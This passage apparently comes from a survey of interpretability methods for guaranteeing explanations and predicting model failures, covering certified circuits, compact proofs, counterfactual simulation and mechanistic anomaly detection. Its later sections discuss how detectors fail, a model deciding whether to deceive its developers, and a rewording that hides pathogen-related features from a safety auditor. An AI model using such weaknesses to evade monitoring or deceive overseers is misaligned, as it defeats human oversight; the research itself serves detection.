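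The result also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. In one MNIST experiment, Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct class keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Ordinary circuits then had about five neurons and certified circuits had about twelve, and 73% of the ordinary circuits met this requirement throughout the region.

In the patching test, circuits found by setting the removed components to zero held in 38% to 58% of cases, and circuits found by setting them to average values held in 33% to 63%. Certification took longer in this test, up to an hour and a half for CIFAR-10, and the verifier did not settle 31% of the checks on the CIFAR-10 network's ordinary circuits. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the ordinary ones (17 neurons against 20).

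A certificate of patching-robustness is informative only if the patching region is large enough to change what the removed components do. Activations from nearby images are close to the original ones, so the removed components still contribute most of what they did before. If the region contains only the reference image, they keep exactly their original activations, and even an empty circuit passes the test.

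### Wider regions need larger circuits

When Hadad and colleagues enlarged the input region, the certified circuits grew.

| Network | Radius | Ordinary circuits that hold | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (34 neurons) | 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 |
| | 0.01 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| | 0.05 | 0% | 28.8 |
| TaxiNet (8 filters) | 0.001 | 62.2% | 6.1 |
| | 0.005 | 9.5% | 6.8 |
| | 0.01 | 2.0% | 7.9 |

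At the largest radius, the TaxiNet circuit is nearly the whole network, so it is accurate but explains nothing. Some of this growth may occur because proofs are harder in larger regions, so the verifier can confirm fewer components as safe to remove. But none of the ordinary MNIST circuits stayed accurate throughout a region of radius 0.05, so the smaller circuits do fail there.

Even a radius of 0.05 is much smaller than the shifts people care about. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, which is a change of 1 on the same scale, or a hundred times the radius of 0.01 in the main experiment. A new camera changes brightness, sharpness and colour across the whole picture, and a new language or task is not a change in pixel values.

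Researchers also cannot build a large region out of many small ones. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so filling a box twice as wide takes $2^{784}$ boxes of the original size, a number with 237 digits. Researchers can certify a new circuit around images from the new camera, but that amounts to explaining the network again.

One can easily check whether an image falls inside a certified region by comparing it with the reference images pixel by pixel, but almost every new photograph would fall outside. An anchor gives a weaker guarantee, though in the loan data a typical anchor applied to a useful share of new cases.

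### Certifying against changes in the dataset

A circuit also depends on the examples researchers use to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) guarantee that a component's place in the circuit will not change if a limited number of these examples are added, deleted or substituted. They delete each example with probability $p$, run an existing search method on the rest, and repeat this many times. A component is in the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, and out if more than a share $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise, its status is undecided.

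Changing $r$ examples can affect a run only if at least one of them survives the deletions, which has a probability of $1 - p^r$. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most that much. It stays above one half if

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers up to five changes. The five examples can be anything, including photographs from a new camera, but the guarantee would not cover replacing a whole dataset of a hundred photographs.

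This method needs no verifier, so Anani and colleagues could apply it to larger networks, including GPT-2 small on the task of naming who receives an object. They also tested image circuits on altered and unusual pictures, a kind of shift that a pixel ball does not cover. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. The proof does not guarantee this improvement, because it concerns which components belong to the circuit and does not bound the circuit's error on any input.

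### Proofs that cover every input

For a small enough task, the guaranteed region can be the whole input space. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences. In these networks, the single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output.

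Running a network on every sequence proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. An explanation can shorten the proof. Because attention produces a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that a network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences. These contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other distinct number. For 5, 12, 40, 9, the simpler sequences include 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9. The proof then checks roughly $64^3$ combinations instead of $64^4$.

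Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For any part of the network that the explanation does not cover, the proof assumes the worst possible behavior.

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less compute than the first but loses less than five percentage points. The third needs sixteen times less compute than the second but loses another 25 points, and it would prove only 35% without one refinement. A proof that bounds two quantities separately can combine worst cases from different inputs, even though both quantities depend on the same input in a real sequence. The refinement reduces this mismatch, the same problem that Hadad and colleagues solve with a shared input.

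A wrong explanation cannot make such a proof false, but it does weaken the bound. Gross and colleagues assumed that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, and the bounds were generally tighter for networks where this was closer to true. Proof length and bound tightness are therefore ways to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them as measures of its simplicity and accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare rival explanations of networks that learn operations such as combining two permutations. Its own explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier ones.

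The bound applies to the network's accuracy averaged over all sequences with equal weight, but it also implies weaker bounds for some other distributions. If a new source makes no sequence more than twice as likely as before, the error rate can at most double, so a network with a proved accuracy of 95.3% is still right at least 90.6% of the time. A larger shift could concentrate on sequences where the network fails. In a typical network here, the copying step is unreliable for numbers up to about 6. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of such numbers, so they hardly affect the average, but they would make up all the input from a source that produced only those numbers.

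Worst-case errors also compound. If each of 100 steps can be off by 1%, the total error could reach 170%, although independent random errors would typically add up to about 10%. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the network's matrices separately, the combined error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors, much as the physicists in the renormalisation agenda do for the components they neglect. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes a more practical obstacle for larger models, since researchers have so far written these proofs by hand.

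### Will verification reach language models?

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for the most advanced models, and that transformers are especially difficult. They reply that verification is improving quickly and that their method will reach larger networks as it does. This is a reasonable expectation about size, since verifiers already handle image networks with millions of parameters. But better verifiers don't help with choosing the region, because someone still has to describe a new camera or a new kind of request as a precise set of inputs before a verifier can prove anything about it.

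Seven months later, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, made progress on both problems. They obtained the first formal guarantees for sparse autoencoders and transcoders in language models, including GPT-2. Their region covers changes in wording. For each word in a sentence, it includes the vectors that represent the word's synonyms and all the vectors in between. A ten-word sentence with five choices for each word has almost ten million versions, and the region contains all of them. The verifier bounds how far the sparse autoencoder's or transcoder's reconstruction can be from the model's activations.

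The guarantee covers one layer at a time. Verifiers cannot yet follow the region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer from the activations of altered sentences. No proof shows that this region contains the activations of every possible rewording. The bounds were also fairly loose. For the sparse autoencoder at an early layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff could typically prove that the error was below 1 in each coordinate, but rewording a sentence can change the activations by about that much. Both the bounds and the largest errors they could actually produce were worse in later layers, which means that the tools are less accurate there.

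At the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only eight or nine of the sparse autoencoder's 20 most active features in the top 20. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about two remained. In one example, a slight rewording replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on these features would have let the request through.

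Training the autoencoder to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the proved error by about 90% at one layer, but the proof still guaranteed only two or three of the top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of the single-synonym tests. When the model's behaviour changes, a faithful list of features may have to change too, so a guarantee that the list stays the same is useful only where the model's behaviour is stable.

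## Using known mechanisms to predict failures on new inputs

Certified regions are too small to contain most of the inputs a model receives in use. An operator can instead run the model on a new input and check whether the mechanism behind its correct answers on familiar inputs is also working on the new one. Huang and colleagues built such a check for language models, and under distribution shift it usually predicted whether an answer was right better than the model's own confidence did.

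### Finding where the network holds a variable

The check requires knowing an algorithm for the task and where the network holds each of the algorithm's intermediate results. Researchers search for these places with interchange interventions, a form of patching. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares the technique to debugging. A programmer pauses a program on two different inputs, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the output changes accordingly, the variable controls it.

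A language model has no labelled variables, and an intermediate result is usually spread over many of the numbers in an activation. Distributed alignment search therefore learns which directions carry it. Let $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ be the activations at the same place for two prompts, and let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular directions of length one. The intervention is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

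This replaces the part of the base activation that lies along the chosen directions with the same part of the source activation, and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the only chosen direction is (0.6, 0.8). A base activation of (3, 1) has a component of 2.6 along this direction, and a source activation of (0, 2) has a component of 1.6. The new activation is (2.4, 0.2), which has the source's component of 1.6 along the direction and the base's component at right angles to it.

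The known algorithm determines which answer the altered run should give. Training adjusts the directions, not the model, so that the model gives that answer as often as possible. The share of altered runs that give the expected answer is called interchange intervention accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

### Checking a variable on a new prompt

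One of their tasks asks whether an item's price falls within a range. The algorithm, which earlier research had found in a similar model, checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, the best place to find the results of both checks was the whole-number part of the item's price. The lower-bound result was in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound result in layers 11 and 12.

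Suppose all the familiar prompts gave prices in dollars, and a new prompt asks whether an item priced at 7 lira costs between 5 and 10 lira. The model answers yes. If it used the algorithm, both checks must have succeeded, and its activations should contain both results.

Counterfactual simulation tests this by inserting those results into the model's runs on verified prompts, familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. One verified prompt might ask about an item at 6 dollars and a range of 8 to 12. The model outputs no because the item is too cheap, although the upper-bound check succeeds. The researcher replaces the lower-bound result in this run with the one from the lira prompt. If the lira prompt's activations encode a successful check, the answer should change to yes. The same replacement should leave the answer at no in a verified prompt where the item is too expensive.

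The researcher repeats this with other verified prompts, then does the same for the upper-bound check. An item at 11 dollars with a range of 3 to 9, for example, should switch from no to yes. For a variable $V$, the score of the new prompt $x$ is the share of $k$ verified prompts $b_1, \dots, b_k$ on which the network does what the algorithm predicts:

$$s(x) = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf 1\big[\,N_{V \leftarrow V(x)}(b_i) = E_{V \leftarrow v}(b_i)\,\big].$$

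Here $N_{V \leftarrow V(x)}(b_i)$ is the network's answer to $b_i$ with the activations for $V$ taken from $x$, and $E_{V \leftarrow v}(b_i)$ is the algorithm's answer with $V$ set to $v$, the value inferred for the new prompt. If the two answers match on 14 of 16 verified prompts, the score is 0.875. Using many verified prompts averages out the effect of their other content. A second version of the score uses the probabilities of the expected words, which avoids parsing the answers.

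Huang and colleagues observed that the model might also take a shortcut: if an item is below the lower bound, it might answer no without checking the upper bound. A missing upper-bound result on such a prompt would not be a fault.

Value probing uses the same directions but inserts nothing. It trains a linear classifier on verified prompts to predict the variable's value from those directions, and scores a new prompt by the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. The score should be low when the activation lies between the values seen in training or far from all of them. Value probing needs much less computation than counterfactual simulation, and neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

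### Five tasks and ten shifts

Besides price ranges, the tasks were naming the recipient of an object, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam, and pretending, when instructed, not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, Huang and colleagues made two changes to the prompts that should not affect a model using the right algorithm. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, because a predictor of errors can only be tested if the model makes some.

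The predictions were evaluated by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

The comparisons included the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its own words) and a probe trained to separate right from wrong answers using the activations at the last word of the prompt. The table shows seven of the ten shifts, and each row uses the best of four versions of confidence for that shift.

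| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-word probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recipient, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City's country, different language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| City's country, different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
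| MMLU, distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, but the size of its lead varied widely. On the reworded Harry Potter question, it beat confidence by less than the variation between repeated runs, and on longer passages confidence was clearly better.

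Results on familiar prompts would not have revealed this ranking. The last-word probe scored 0.955 on familiar price prompts, ahead of counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but dropped to 0.627 when the currency changed. On the recipient task, it fell from 0.822 to 0.444 when the question was reworded, so it tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

Huang and colleagues also varied the strength of a single shift. The familiar prompts about a city's country began with one worked example, while the shifted prompts began with two, both about cities in the same country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation scored almost the same (0.933 and 0.932). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence scored 0.739 at best, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931. Counterfactual simulation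 scored above 0.91 for all seven countries they tested.

There is little evidence about larger models. On familiar prompts about cities, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 and confidence scored 0.649 for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the cost.

### Does the causal role explain the advantage?

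The attention patterns in the bracket networks predicted behaviour whether or not the networks relied on them. Huang and colleagues argue that a causal role matters once the inputs change. They probed many places in the network and found that many predicted correctness on familiar prompts. Only a few still did so under shift, and those were the ones that affected the model's answers.

Prediction also depends on how the causal variables are used. With the changed currency, a probe trained on these variables to separate right from wrong answers scored only 0.693, compared with 0.777 for value probing and 0.856 for counterfactual simulation. This is likely because a correctness probe learns whatever distinguished the errors in its training prompts, and a new currency may produce errors of another kind. But value probing did worse than the correctness probe on several other shifts, so reading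 the variable's value isn't reliably better.

A strong causal effect doesn't guarantee that an activation will predict whether the model's answer is correct. Some activations in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily, whether or not it then gets the answer right. If so, these variables can't be used to predict failures in later steps.

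Campos and colleagues tested both methods on code, with mixed results. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b judged whether programs were correct, and the methods predicted whether each verdict could be trusted. For Qwen, value probing still beat confidence by 0.09 in AUC-ROC when the programs were in a different language from those used to set it up, and it beat the best method without causal information by 0.04. The advantage did not hold consistently for gpt-oss, or when the programming tasks came from a different benchmark.

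In this study, the gain came from the learned directions, and the interventions added nothing important. One would expect the opposite from Huang and colleagues' tasks, where value probing was usually the weaker method. An operator would have to compare the two methods on the task at hand, and could save a lot of computation if the less compute-intensive one is enough.

### What a correct answer leaves open

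All of these scores measure how well the methods predict whether the model's answer is correct, not whether the explanation holds. GPT-2 small usually gives the correct answer on sentences that repeat both names. If a check found the algorithm's variables missing on those sentences, it would correctly show that the explanation doesn't hold there, but it would usually be scored as a false alarm because the model's answer was correct.

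A wrong answer can also get a high score. Suppose the model misreads the price of 7 lira as 1. It then correctly finds that 1 is below the lower bound of 5, stores a failed check and answers no. If the researcher infers the variable's value from this answer, the model will respond as predicted on all the verified prompts, and the wrong answer will score highly. The researcher could avoid this by working out the value from the prices in the prompt, but would then already know the correct answer and would not need to predict whether the model found it.

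Counterfactual simulation tests the explanation fairly directly. It changes a variable and compares the network's response with the algorithm's, as the interventional definition of a domain in the first section requires. However, it covers only the steps from the variable to the output, and the misread price shows that the step from the prompt to the variable can fail separately. Nobody has yet set a tolerance for this score and checked whether it marks the boundary of an explanation's domain.

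The method also requires a known algorithm. For MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to abstract algebra, Huang and colleagues could use only the mechanism by which the model selects a lettered option. On familiar questions this scored 0.785, slightly below confidence at 0.810, and its lead with the distracting option was modest. They see this as evidence that partial knowledge is still useful. It seems equally fair to conclude that knowing how a model selects a letter reveals little about whether it knows the subject.

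The compute required is another obstacle, because the model must run once per verified prompt for every token of the answer. In the price task, Huang and colleagues scored the first 98 tokens of each answer, so one check with 16 verified prompts would take 1,568 passes through the network, compared with 98 for the answer itself.

False alarms would also be common, because wrong answers are much rarer in real traffic than in the tests, where they made up half of all answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a check with an AUC-ROC of 0.856 can catch about 80% of wrong answers while flagging 25% of right ones. The model was right on 91% of the prompts in the new currency. Out of 1,000 such prompts, the check would flag about 72 of the 90 wrong answers and 228 of the 910 right ones, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

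Both methods also require the new prompt before they can assess it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition on the harder problem of forecasting failures in advance. Entrants receive an olympiad-level maths problem that a model has solved, and must predict from the model's internals whether it will also solve altered versions, such as the same triangle with different side lengths. The organisers' first attempts used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on its activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on its uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time, with margins of error of roughly 8 and 10 points respectively. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe hardly beat it.

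### Estimating a vision model's accuracy from its circuits

A hospital might want to know how accurate a tissue classifier will be on its own slides before anyone has labelled them. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, estimate this from the circuits of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Their method needs no algorithm for the task. It gives every connection $e$ in the network $M$ a weight,

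$$c(e) = \mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M_{\setminus e}(x),\, M(x)\big)\big],$$

which is how much the output changes on average when the connection is ablated. The images need no labels.

To choose between models before deployment, Peng and colleagues propose the Dependency Depth Bias, the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight of deep connections to that of shallow ones. Models that relied more on their deeper layers tended to do better on new kinds of images, presumably because early layers respond to surface details such as texture. The researchers compared up to 144 models per dataset on images in new artistic styles, from new hospitals and from wildlife cameras in new places. The average of three correlation measures between the score and accuracy on the new images was 0.766, compared with 0.632 for the best earlier measure, accuracy on familiar images.

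The 13.4% gain that Peng and colleagues report is the difference between these two averages. It overstates the benefit for someone who only wants to pick the best model, because that depends on ranking the models correctly, and *Inside-Out* shows much smaller gains in ranking. The rank correlation was 0.897 for artistic styles, against 0.878 for accuracy on familiar images. For new hospitals it was 0.820, against 0.802 for a confidence-based method.

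After deployment, the task is to predict how one model's accuracy changes from one batch of images to another. The pattern of deep and shallow connections didn't help, because its relationship to accuracy reversed between datasets. Peng and colleagues instead calculate a Circuit Shift Score, the distance between the model's circuit on familiar images and its circuit on new ones. The best version ranks all the connections in each circuit by weight and compares the two rankings. Its average correlation with accuracy was 0.811, compared with 0.470 for the best earlier measure.

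| Images | What changes | Circuit Shift Score | Best earlier measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (PACS) | Artistic style | 0.983 | 0.617 |
| Satellite photographs (FMoW) | Region and year | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | Hospital and patient | 0.807 | 0.273 |
| Objects (ImageNet) | Blur, weather, sketches | 0.961 | 0.957 |

The tissue slides are the most persuasive case, since there are 34 of them and the earlier measures were close to useless on them. The result for artistic styles is weaker than it looks. According to the supplement to *Inside-Out*, the nine test sets were three styles, each split at random into three parts, so there were only three different shifts to rank.

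Banerjee and colleagues tested both measures against their own circuit score on datasets with more classes. The Circuit Shift Score's rank correlation with accuracy fell from 0.98 on 7 classes to 0.81 on 65 and 0.70 on 345, and its average error in estimating accuracy rose from 2 percentage points to 10. Their own score also declined on the larger datasets, though less steeply. They point out that the Circuit Shift Score has to be calibrated on images that resemble the shifts it will be used on. Peng and colleagues set their alarm threshold with artificial distortions such as fog, noise and cartoon effects, which may not resemble the changes a new microscope makes to slide images.

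A large Circuit Shift Score means the important connections have changed, so an explanation that lists them probably needs revision. But Peng and colleagues tested the score only against accuracy, and a model can reach the same answers through different connections. Finding a circuit for 32 images takes about 1.6 seconds, 13 times as long as classifying them, although a cruder approximation is about five times faster. Like the faithfulness gap for sparse autoencoders, the score describes a whole batch, so one unusual slide would barely change it.

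## Detecting outputs produced for an unusual reason

Counterfactual simulation works only if a researcher already knows an algorithm for the task. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes a check without this requirement. A program could find an explanation of a model's behaviour on trusted inputs, then test whether the same explanation accounts for the output on each new input. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Nobody has built such a program yet, but researchers have tested simpler detectors, most of which compare a model's activations on a new input with those on trusted inputs. These detectors work very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

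### A diamond in a vault

ARC's example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner uses it to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. The owner can't tell from the predicted images whether a plan is good, because a robber could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras and the images would look the same.

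The owner collects situations where nobody has tampered with anything, so the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it does. A program then searches for an explanation of how the model's weights turn these inputs into predictions of an undisturbed diamond. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

Next, the program takes a new input for which the model again predicts a diamond on camera. Suppose that in the model's simulation, a robber replaces the diamond between two frames of video. The arrangement of atoms is then not stable, and the images match only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation does not account for this prediction, so the program flags it.

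More generally, let $f(x)$ be a number calculated from the model's output, such as the predicted probability that the diamond stays in view. For a new input $x^*$, ARC asks how much of the difference between $f(x^*)$ and its average $\mathbb E[f]$ over trusted inputs comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on those trusted inputs.

An explanation will usually combine many mechanisms. It may even include tampering, since the model may consider tampering slightly possible on trusted inputs. In the simplest case, each mechanism $k$ accounts for a separate share $p_k$ of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, and the owner is confident that the bad mechanisms together account for less than $\varepsilon$. A set $S$ of mechanisms is "plausibly good" if

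$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

For each new input, the program looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the prediction. If it finds one that explains almost nothing, it treats the prediction as suspicious.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in 95% of cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 4.9% because guards stop a robber, and in 0.1% because of tampering. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a plausibly good set must include the first two mechanisms but can leave out tampering, so the program flags any prediction that depends on tampering. If the guards accounted for only 0.5% of cases, a plausibly good set could leave them out too, and the program would also flag a successful defence. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would prevent this false alarm, but the owner would need a cleaner trusted set to justify the smaller value.

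### An explanation nobody has to read

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the explanation as a text in a formal language that may be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm reads the explanation and uses it to make predictions, so no person has to understand it. By contrast, the three-step account of how GPT-2 small names the recipient of an object is meant for people to understand.

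The explanation can be what ARC calls a heuristic argument, rather than a proof. ARC is trying to formalise these arguments, which work through a calculation step by step and treat quantities as independent unless the argument gives a reason why they are related. If a model is good at predicting camera footage, the argument has to show which activations are correlated and how this leads to accurate predictions, rather than just assert that the model predicts well.

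Christiano gives an example from number theory of the same output occurring for two different reasons. A quick test for whether $n$ is prime checks whether $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes for every whole number $x$, but so does 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. A slightly better test can tell such numbers from primes.

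In every case Christiano knew of where a calculation could give the same result through two clearly distinct mechanisms, there was an efficient way to tell which one had operated. He had no general argument that this must be so, so he asked readers for counterexamples. If there are exceptions, some anomalies may be impossible to detect in practice.

### Unusual activations and unusual mechanisms

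A common and much simpler detector measures how far an activation is from the trusted ones. For an activation $h$, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the trusted activations vary in each direction and how those variations are related. A deviation therefore counts for more in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary.

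ARC's post distinguishes its proposal from this kind of outlier detection because a model can process a strange input in the normal way or an innocuous input in a strange way. Consider a network that outputs the larger of two units, $a$ and $b$. On trusted inputs, the two are independent and normally distributed, with means of 5 and 2 respectively and standard deviations of 1. The output comes from $a$ on more than 98% of these inputs.

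| New input | Distance | Trusted inputs at least this far out | Output comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 10,\ b = 2$ | 5.0 | about 4 in a million | $a$, as usual |
| $a = 3.4,\ b = 3.6$ | 2.3 | about 8 in 100 | $b$ |

A distance-based detector would flag the first input and probably miss the second. The explanation that the output equals $a$ is exactly right for the first input but off by 0.2 for the second. With a tolerance of 0.1, only the first input would be inside the explanation's domain of validity.

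### Models trained to answer in two ways

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested detectors on models that it had trained to use two mechanisms. Each training question mentioned a person, as in "Does Alice think that this city has a population greater than a million?" The models learned to answer correctly if the name was Alice and, if it was Bob, to follow a rule of thumb that gives the correct answer only some of the time.

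The detectors were trained only on easy Alice questions and then had to pick out the Bob questions from a set of hard ones. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUC-ROC of 0.95 for the first experiments, published in December 2023. But a detector could have achieved this score just by responding to an unfamiliar name, without detecting any change in how the model reached its answer.

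*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each way of answering. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter and 12 other names of each kind. This made detection harder for most kinds of question, often much harder.

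They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 12 kinds of question, from arithmetic to the sentiment of a text, and left out the cases where a model had failed to learn the second way of answering. The table gives some of the detectors' average AUC-ROC scores, where 0.5 is random guessing.

| What the detector uses | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
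| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of ablating heads, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects of ablating heads, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Sparse autoencoder features never active on trusted inputs | – | 0.737 |
| Activations, with access to unlabelled test questions | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor compares how isolated an activation is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. The detectors in the third and fourth rows estimate how much ablating each attention head would change the model's preference between "Yes" and "No". These estimates are closer to ARC's question because they concern which parts of the model produce the answer, but on average they helped little with Mistral and did worse than activations with Llama. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* also reports that none of the mechanistic methods in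 EleutherAI's earlier experiments consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

The last detector in the table did best because it could look for directions in which the test activations varied more than the trusted ones. Like the measure of subspace drift for sparse autoencoders, it needs a batch of new inputs, so an operator could use it to find a recurring problem in past traffic but not to stop an anomaly the first time it occurs.

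The averages hide large differences between tasks. With the right detector, scores on most of the arithmetic tasks reached 1.000 for both models. On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.909 for Mistral and only 0.494 for Llama, although Llama had learned to answer these questions in two ways. Nobody knows whether this gap exists because Llama is the more capable model or is specific to this pair of models.

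Some of the results are encouraging for ARC's idea. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 for Mistral on questions where both ways of answering give the same answer, compared with 0.790 where the answers differ, so it was detecting more than wrong answers. It is less clear that it was detecting the mechanism, because the activations also contain information about the name. Different detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks (for example, the correlation between Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor was 0.97), and they did well mainly where a linear boundary separated the two groups of questions.

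The scores also don't measure how often a detector would raise false alarms under distribution shift. They compare hard Bob questions with hard Alice questions, so a detector gets a perfect score if every Bob question looks stranger than every Alice question, even if all of them look very strange compared with the easy trusted ones. EleutherAI's plots for the population questions show a clear separation between easy and hard Alice questions in the middle of the network. An operator who set the alarm threshold using only trusted inputs might therefore get a false alarm on almost every hard Alice question.

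An even larger shift occurred by accident in the science questions, where over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set. The best detector scored only 0.642 for Mistral on these questions. Mistral's sentiment questions had no such extreme shift, but the detectors still averaged 0.488, so a change in the balance of answers can't be the only cause of failure.

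In a small experiment, the Mahalanobis detector scored about 0.8 at identifying images altered to fool an ordinary image classifier. It did no better than chance when the classifier had been trained to resist such alterations.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to try to measure the mechanism more directly. These functions estimate how strongly a model's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same weights. If an output depends on weights in a way that no trusted example does, the model has probably used a different mechanism. Unlike an activation distance, this measure should not be affected by an input that merely looks odd.

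Training a model to switch when a name appears is also quite artificial. ARC's post suggests more natural tests, such as a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The language model may produce the mistake because it lacks the fact itself, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A good detector given examples of only the first kind of mistake should flag the second.

### The same mechanism in a different world

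Even a perfect detector of mechanisms might not show that the diamond is safe. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Ramana Kumar objected that the explanation is about the model's weights and activations, while the owner cares about the diamond. On trusted inputs, the activations correspond to the state of the diamond. On a new input, the same circuits might run in the same way even though the diamond is gone, because what looked like a representation of lasting objects was only a calculation that gave the right results on trusted inputs.

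The bracket networks that learned only to count are a simple case of this. On the badly nested string `())()(`, such a network counts as usual and wrongly answers "true". The explanation "it counts" predicts this answer, so a detector would rightly find nothing unusual.

Christiano replied that he was much less worried about a model that is simply mistaken, since its developers can train it on the new data. This is reasonable if they learn of the mistake, but they can't detect it from a mechanism that hasn't changed, so someone would still have to check the answers another way.

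He was more concerned with a model that correctly predicts what the cameras will show when the diamond is gone. He doubted that the mechanism could stay the same in this case, because the model has to take account of whatever makes the empty vault look full, such as a fake diamond or a doctored video feed, and this factor played no part in its predictions on the trusted inputs. He asked for a concrete counterexample and said he could not find one.

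Vikrant Varma raised the case of a model that reasons on every input, including the trusted ones, about whether to deceive its developers. The explanation of its normal behaviour would then already include this reasoning. Christiano's answer relies on the search over partial explanations. On trusted inputs, the model always concludes that it should tell the truth, so a partial explanation can replace the reasoning with that fixed conclusion and still account for the behaviour. That partial explanation fails on an input where the model decides to lie, so the program flags the output.

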